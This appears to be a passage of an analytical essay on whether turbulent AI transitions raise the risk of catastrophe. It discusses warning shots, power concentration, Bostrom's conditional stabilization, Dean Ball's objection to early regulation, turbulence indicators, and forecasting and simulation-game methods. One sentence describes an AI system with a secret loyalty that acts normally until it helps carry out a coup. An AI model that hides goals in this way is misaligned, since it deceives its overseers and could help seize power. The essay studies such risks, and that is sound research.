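Small disasters can do good as warnings. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents likely to affect other countries. In the United States, Senator Estes Kefauver had struggled to pass a bill on medicines until the public learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a version in 1962. Its best-known provision makes companies prove that their drugs work, even though thalidomide's problem was safety, because legislators used the bill they already had. A warning therefore does the most good when somebody has already prepared a sensible response. The AI companies' pauses in 2026 also came after alarming incidents, but no new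 law had followed by the end of November.

The value of a small disaster as a warning depends on how people react and how far the disaster could spread. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a smaller disaster would frighten governments into halving it. If the smaller disaster has a 3% chance of growing into the catastrophe itself, the total risk is 3% + 97% × 5%, or about 7.9%. This is an improvement, though the calculation leaves out the harm to the smaller disaster's victims. If the chance of escalation is above about 5.3%, the total risk is higher than the original 10%. If the disaster is equally likely to halve the later risk or to start a reckless arms race that raises it to 15%, the average later risk is still 10%, and any chance of escalation increases the total.

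Some dangers come without smaller incidents that could serve as warnings. An AI system with a secret loyalty would behave normally until it helped carry out a coup, and gradual disempowerment might never cause an accident to investigate.

Cotton-Barratt accepts that a nuclear war could in theory do some good by frightening the survivors out of building dangerous AI, but he considers this unlikely. He expects that many people and most technical knowledge would survive, so AI development could resume. The surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, which would give them more reason to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for safety work or a pause. He states these views briefly and without historical evidence, but the race model also links enmity to carelessness. The aftermath of the Second World War is mixed evidence, since it brought both the United Nations and a nuclear arms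 race.

Disruption could also bring down a bad regime before it becomes permanent. A dictator who has not yet automated the police can still fall to a banking crisis or a divided army. But the same upheaval could destroy a good constitution, or give somebody worse control of the partly automated police. Disruption helps here only if the likely replacements are better than the current rulers.

### Power in fewer hands or in different hands

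Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration from permutation, which helps show who gains and who loses from such upheavals. In this invented example, four groups of equal size hold a total of 100 units of power.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| After permutation | 5 | 15 | 20 | 60 |
| After concentration | 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Permutation ruins A, harms B slightly, and benefits C and D. Power is as unequal as before, but different people hold it. People who support redistribution for unselfish reasons have little reason to favour this because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, they usually want to reduce inequality, and swapping a few poor people with rich ones does not do that. Concentration harms everyone except A.

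The table understates the harm from concentration, because most people value extra power less the more they have. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Both options give them control of one life on average.

Permutation is also easier to reverse than concentration. If A loses its position in one upheaval, it may recover in the next, but there may never be another upheaval once A holds 97 units and an automated army. Someone who cares mainly about the long-run outcome should therefore worry more about concentration, even though permutation may be more violent.

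A calm transition can concentrate wealth while hardly changing who is at the top. The owners of capital might gradually come to receive almost all income while courts and markets worked normally. They would have a selfish reason to describe any challenge to their position as dangerous turbulence, so anyone who proposes a policy for the sake of stability should explain whose position it would protect.

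### The price of imposed stability

Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligent AI could lead to the discovery of a weapon that can destroy humanity and is cheap and easy to build. The world might then need drastic measures to stay stable, because containing the weapon might require far more cooperation and surveillance than governments have ever managed.

Bostrom and colleagues want somebody to take the necessary measures in time if global coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically, an aim they call "conditional stabilization". These measures might include intensive worldwide surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top that can defeat any threat to its supremacy. They do not call for any of this under ordinary conditions, but they want the option to exist in case it is needed.

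But somebody would have to build that option before the emergency and then decide whether the emergency was real. Suppose 2% of alarming discoveries truly threaten humanity, and experts flag 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 alarming discoveries, they would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones, so only about 16% of the flagged discoveries would be dangerous.

Whether to act on such an alarm depends on how much harm stabilisation would do. If ignoring a real threat would destroy the future, ignoring an alarm loses 16% of the future's value on average. A permanent surveillance state that made the future 30% worse would therefore do more harm than ignoring the alarm, even if it always prevented the disaster. Temporary controls that made the future 1% worse would clearly be worthwhile, but whoever runs them may refuse to give them up, as Higgs's account of emergency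 powers suggests.

A dominant world power would also impose its mistakes on everyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has been resilient because it has many parts that fail for different reasons. If five independent powers each have a 10% chance of ruining themselves, the chance that all five do is 0.001%, whereas a single world power would have a 10% chance of ruining everyone. This advantage shrinks if all five rely on the same AI models, and it disappears if one power's mistake can destroy the other four. Bostrom and colleagues want stabilisation to be available for that situation.

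### Early rules and Ball's objection

Ordinary regulation can also stabilise a bad arrangement. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency", and that governments might lock in a "suboptimal dynamic" before they understood the technology.

Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80% to 90% and fears something close to a smooth loss of human influence. In his account, prosperity has benefited most people because capital and labour needed each other, and AI could end that mutual dependence while the economy grew enormously. A few people might live off rents while most others were left with work such as caring for one another.

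Freely downloadable AI models illustrate Ball's objection to early rules. These models might stop a handful of companies from becoming too powerful, in which case rules that drove them out would cause the imbalance he fears. But Ball admits that such models might be a terrible idea, and thinks nobody knows enough yet to decide. Wiblin (2025), in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, adds that regulators might focus on rogue AI when concentrated power was the greater danger, or create an agency that interest groups then captured.

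Railways show how long an early choice can last. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies by making one track width the standard for most new lines, and British trains still use it. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War, and Jedlička attributes the country's adoption of the British standard largely to the Union's victory. An upheaval can therefore fix a choice as firmly as a law can. Inaction can too, because companies build products and customers come to depend on them while a government waits.

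Ball also says that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Reacting works for dangers that give clear warnings while people can still respond, but works badly for a secretly loyal AI system or a slow loss of bargaining power. Ball does make exceptions. He opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, the next year. He favours disclosure rules, protection for whistleblowers, and specific defences against biological and cyber attacks.

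Ball gave the interview in September 2025. He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build an AI policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He now has a stake in how governments regulate AI companies, though he held these views before taking the job.

The objection is strongest against rules that are hard to repeal. A legislature can easily drop a duty to publish safety tests if it proves useless. A licensing system that left only three companies in the market would be much harder to undo, because they would fight to keep it.

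### The claim that survives

Whether a government can reduce turbulence without making other things worse depends largely on how it does so. If it revises treaties sooner, trains its officials or helps displaced workers find new work, people remain at least as able as before to notice and correct mistakes. But if it censors alarming news, bans strikes or gives one agency control of every powerful AI system, it may make the transition calmer by removing the means of correcting mistakes, which could increase the danger of a bad permanent order.

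The claim about turbulence therefore needs a fourth condition. Besides having equally fast progress, equally dangerous machines and equally good governments, the two transitions being compared must leave people equally able to see what is happening and change course. The defensible claim is that, under these conditions, the more turbulent transition is usually more likely to end in catastrophe or to leave a worse civilisation behind.

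## How turbulence and its effects can be assessed

Testing this claim requires measuring how turbulent a transition is and separately estimating the effects of that turbulence. A government could keep perfect records of strikes, delayed legislation and broken agreements without knowing whether any of them makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Signs of turbulence

No existing statistic measures turbulence as defined here, so an observer has to infer it from signs in different areas. The table gives one sign for each of five areas. The labour figure comes from payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and the trust figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey. The losses from online crime appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the expectations of war appear in Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not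 likely* (2026).

| Area | Indicator | Recent value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to their peers | 19% lower (June 2026) | Whether AI is the cause, and whether these people find other work |
| Public order | Losses from online crime reported to the FBI | Nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022 | Riots, political violence and unreported crime |
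| Trust in institutions | Share of Americans who trust the federal government always or most of the time | 17% (September 2025) | Trust in courts and local government, and whether the distrust is deserved |
| Regulatory delay | Time from the proposal of the EU's AI Act to the start of its first duties for high-risk systems | More than six and a half years | Whether the rules are any good, and how fast the EU could act in an emergency |
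| Great powers | Share of Americans who think a world war is likely within five years | 46% (May 2026) | What leaders believe, and whether rival governments can reach each other in a crisis |

Most of these signs could worsen without turbulence. A fall in young people's employment is disruption, but a country with good wage insurance might absorb it. Losses from online crime grow partly because more business moves online. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects these losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Losses near the higher figure would suggest that criminals were adapting faster than banks and the police.

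Regulatory delay comes closest to measuring how fast institutions adapt, but the figure in the table describes a single law. Researchers could get a better measure by following a fixed sample of, say, 200 laws, treaties and technical standards. Each year a panel would judge how many no longer fit the circumstances they were written for, and how many of those had been repaired. These counts would provide estimates of both rates in the definition of turbulence. Panel members would often disagree about what counts as obsolete, but they would all be judging the same items.

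### Why a single index would mislead

Combining the five signs into one number could be misleading. Suppose analysts score each area from 0 (calm) to 10 (complete breakdown) in two different years.

| | Labour | Public order | Trust | Delay | Great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Year B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With equal weights, both years score 4. If labour counts for 40% and each other area for 15%, year A scores 5 and year B scores 3.75. If relations between great powers count for 40% instead, year A scores 3.5 and year B scores 4.75. Which year scores as more turbulent depends on the weights.

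The right weights depend on the purpose of the index. If it is meant to warn of catastrophe, each area's weight should reflect how much that area raises the risk. But nobody knows that yet, and finding out is the reason for measuring turbulence. A weighted average also assumes that the problems add up independently, but mass unemployment might do far more harm under a government people despise than under one they trust.

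Publishing the five figures separately is safer. A researcher who needs a yes-or-no answer can set a threshold for each area and count how many have been crossed. This also weights the areas, but readers can easily see and change the weighting.

### What past wars can show

Estimating the effects of turbulence is harder. Researchers have studied similar questions using history, forecasts, simulation games and formal models. History has the advantage of drawing on real events, but nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so historians must extrapolate from smaller disasters.

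Estimates of the risk of war depend heavily on extrapolation. The researcher Stephen Clare puts the chance of direct conflict between great powers this century at about 45%. He thinks there is roughly a 10% chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War and a 1% chance of one that causes human extinction.

The 45% comes from weighing two hypotheses about the long peace since 1945. If the risk of such a war is still what it was in earlier centuries, about 2% a year, the chance of 77 peaceful years was 0.98^77, or 21%. If the risk has fallen by 80%, to 0.4% a year, the chance was 73%. Clare initially gave the first hypothesis a probability of 65%, and the long peace lowers this to 35%. The first hypothesis implies a 79% chance of war over the next 77 years and the second implies 27%, so the average, weighted by the updated probabilities, is 45%.

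The same calculation gives about a 5% chance of such a war in the next five years, so the 46% of Americans who think a world war is likely in that time are much more pessimistic than Clare. Their fears are still worth tracking, because leaders who share them may behave more dangerously.

The extinction estimate also depends on how large wars can get. Clare relies on the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who found that war deaths since 1816 fit a power law. In Braumoeller's version, a war that kills four times as many people is roughly half as likely. A given war then has a 1 in 200 chance of killing 30 million soldiers and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion. Clare doubles the last figure because wars also kill civilians, and assumes one new war every two years. After allowing for the possibility that war has become rarer and less likely to escalate, his estimate is about 1%.

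A critic of Clare's estimate used similar data and put the annual extinction risk at about 6 in 100 trillion, roughly two billion times lower. The critic took the deadliest tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014, fitted more than a hundred kinds of curve to them, and used the median result of the best hundred. Most of these curves fall much faster than a power law beyond the largest observed values, and some give extinction a probability of zero. Even in the worst year on record, soldiers' deaths were only 0.15% of the world's population.

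The shape of the curve explains nearly all of the disagreement. Fitting a power law to the same years gave the critic a risk of 0.0122% a year, almost identical to the 0.0124% implied by Clare's estimate. The data can't show which curve is right, because about a hundred curves fit the observed deaths almost perfectly yet give extinction risks from zero to 15.7% a year. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for two decades, told the critic that such calculations "are fun, but they are not science".

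The data have other weaknesses. They begin just after the Napoleonic Wars, and under their narrow definition of a state, only 23 existed in 1816, nearly all in Europe. A less restrictive list has 135. If wars were more common elsewhere, the figures would hide a long-term decline in conflict.

More importantly, neither estimate measures the effect of turbulence, because both average over calm and turbulent years. Neither can account for weapons that did not exist when the data were collected. A power law may overstate the danger of wars fought with rifles and understate that of wars fought with engineered viruses. To test the effect of turbulence historically, researchers would have to rate how well institutions were keeping up in many countries and periods, without looking at what happened next, and then compare how often wars and coups followed.

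### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can consider new technology that historical data leave out. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale.

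| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, which is close to the argument that turbulence raises risk. Others expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which is one way disruption might help.

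However, the survey varied the speed of AI progress but not how well institutions kept up. The fivefold difference by 2100 could come entirely from harder technical problems, entirely from turbulence, or from both. The survey's estimates are also opinions that nobody can check for decades. In addition, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would not necessarily be existential.

Experts who study the same arguments can still disagree widely about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. They then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but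 one of the best was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

In an earlier project (May 2022 to October 2023), the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", which are sets of questions about intermediate events. Researchers can compare the questions by how much the answers would change a forecast of the final outcome. Turbulence could be one of those events. If forecasters would give the same risk of catastrophe whether or not the 2030s were turbulent, they would learn little about catastrophe from measuring turbulence.

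Small differences in wording can change what a forecast means. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety answered Clare's questions, giving 23.5% for a direct conflict between great powers, 25% for a war as bad as the Second World War, and 0.1% for an extinction-level war. The second figure should not exceed the first if both concern great powers, but the forecasters were unsure whether the second question was about great powers. In another case, described in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute originally reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panelists had instead predicted what share of the panel would say that the rapid scenario best matched reality, and the institute corrected its report.

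### Lessons from simulation games

In a simulation game, people act under pressure rather than state what they expect, as forecasters do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions, held between September 2020 and July 2024, of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise about the race to build advanced AI.

Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research effort. It can keep its choices secret. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. Research advances along a fixed "technology tree" towards AI that would transform society as much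 as the steam engine or farming did.

In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked to stop the winner from using its AI. A few games ended in nuclear war or other uses of nuclear weapons. Agreements to slow down were uncommon, and at least one team usually cheated on them. No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI over immediate safety concerns, even though many players knew a lot about AI safety and facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Games went better when governments built trust early or paused development before the final stage.

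The game measures turbulence with a "global stability" score out of 10. The score starts at 7 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because players leave the harms of new technology unaddressed or the United States and China act against each other.

This decline is weak evidence about the real world because the designers partly built it in. They made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and let companies get ahead of governments that did not act early. The same three people designed the game, ran the sessions and drew the lessons, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players came from groups already worried about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the exercise mainly as a teaching tool.

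The players' choices are more informative than the score, because the rules did not force anybody to cheat or attack. Games can reveal dangers that planners have overlooked. For example, teams often neglected computer security and lost their lead when a rival stole their work. But games cannot show how often real leaders, who would have far more to lose, would make the same choices.

To test the claim about turbulence, the game's designers could keep the technology tree the same in every session but give governments four policy actions per turn in half the sessions and two in the rest. If governments with four actions suffered fewer attacks, the difference would come from their ability to adapt, since the technology would advance equally fast. The designers would need about 190 sessions, more than four times as many as in the review, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of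 attacks from 50% to 30%.

### Formal models and tangled causes

Formal models can show exactly which assumptions lead to a conclusion. In Fearon's theory of war, for example, the speed of a power shift can matter even when its total size stays the same. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues omits speed, which helps separate the danger of competition from the danger of haste. But nobody has good measurements of the quantities in these models, such as how much rival teams dislike each other's success, so the models are better at showing that an effect is possible than how large it is.

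Models also tend to cover one mechanism at a time, which is a serious limitation if the worst outcomes have many causes. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will probably be a "hot mess" of problems that reinforce each other. In one of his scenarios, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the construction of data centres. The resulting shortage of computing power widens inequality. After a terrorist group uses AI in an attack, a panicked American government keeps new AI models from the public, and China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

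This scenario combines economic disruption, hasty regulation and a power shift, none of which would be catastrophic alone. An analyst who estimated each danger separately would miss the connections between them. But adding steps to a scenario can make it seem more convincing, even though each one makes it less likely. A forecast of total risk in a turbulent world avoids both problems, because it covers every route to catastrophe without requiring the forecaster to list them.

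### A conditional question in full

To ask for such a forecast, a researcher first has to define high turbulence precisely enough that everyone will later agree on whether it happened. One definition would require at least three of the following events between 2027 and the end of 2032:

- Unemployment in the United States or the European Union rises by four percentage points within two years.
- The government of a G7 country uses emergency powers against domestic unrest for more than 90 days.
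- Trust in the national government falls by a third within three years in at least three G7 countries.
- The European Union, the United States or China postpones the main duties of two AI laws because companies or regulators are not ready.
- Two nuclear-armed great powers break off all official talks on AI and arms control for a year.

The list excludes war because war is one of the possible effects of turbulence. The thresholds are arbitrary, and researchers should repeat the survey with different ones. Even careful definitions can produce awkward cases. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the suspension did not count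 because the models had already been released.

Forecasters would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe between 2033 and 2100, with and without high turbulence by the end of 2032. Starting the count in 2033 ensures that the turbulence comes first, since a catastrophe would itself severely disrupt institutions. They would make both estimates again for slow and for rapid AI progress, to separate the effect of speed from that of turbulence.

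Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, agree with LEAP's median expert that the risk is 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. They also think that the two speeds are equally likely, and that the chance of high turbulence is 60% with rapid progress and 20% with slow progress. Their answers could still differ as follows.

| | Ada, high turbulence | Ada, otherwise | Ben, high turbulence | Ben, otherwise |
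|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any speed of progress | 12% | 2% | 8% | 4.7% |
| Rapid progress | 14% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Slow progress | 6% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

In the top row, Ada and Ben both link turbulence to greater danger, but Ben does so only because turbulence is more common when progress is rapid. At equal speed, he sees no effect from turbulence, while Ada sees an effect of ten percentage points with rapid progress and five with slow progress. Her average is 7.5 points, so a quarter of the ten-point gap in her top row was due to speed. LEAP's published figures fit both forecasters equally well, so they cannot test the claim.

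Two worlds with the same speed of progress could plausibly have different amounts of turbulence, because societies do not always use the time they have. Barak points out that governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change, and therefore doubts that a pause in AI development would automatically help society adapt.

Holding speed constant does not rule out other common causes, such as incompetent government. Researchers could also ask Ada to imagine that a successful programme had updated laws and treaties in time, with the same governments, AI systems and freedom to correct mistakes. Her answer would be closer to an estimate of cause and effect, but nobody could check it.

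### Answers that would count against the claim

The claim would be doubtful if most well-informed forecasters answered like Ben. It would be even more doubtful if they expected less risk in turbulent worlds at the same speed of progress, perhaps because early disasters would frighten governments into acting. If the gap disappeared when they imagined the successful programme, turbulence would be a symptom of bad government or dangerous technology, and updating laws faster would not help much.

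Researchers should compare ratios as well as differences. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.2% with high turbulence and 0.05% without it, while a pessimist puts it at 20% and 5%. Both think turbulence quadruples the risk, even though they disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. If only pessimists gave answers with a large ratio, however, the ratio might reflect general gloom about the future rather than a judgement about turbulence.

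Agreement among forecasters would not prove that turbulence raises the risk of catastrophe, since they may all be relying on the same few essays. The claim would be more convincing if the forecasters who expected turbulence to do harm were also better at predicting nearer events, such as losses from online crime or a major AI accident. If institutions fell far behind the pace of change for several years and none of the expected harms followed, that should lower estimates of the risk, although the worst dangers might still come later.

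The long-run outcome needs its own survey question, because a question about deaths does not cover the possibility that civilisation survives under worse rulers. One of LEAP's questions comes close. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Researchers could ask this again for two scenarios with the same speed of progress, one with high turbulence and one without. They would also have to ask how long the new regimes would last, since a dictatorship in 2040 might be gone by 2050.
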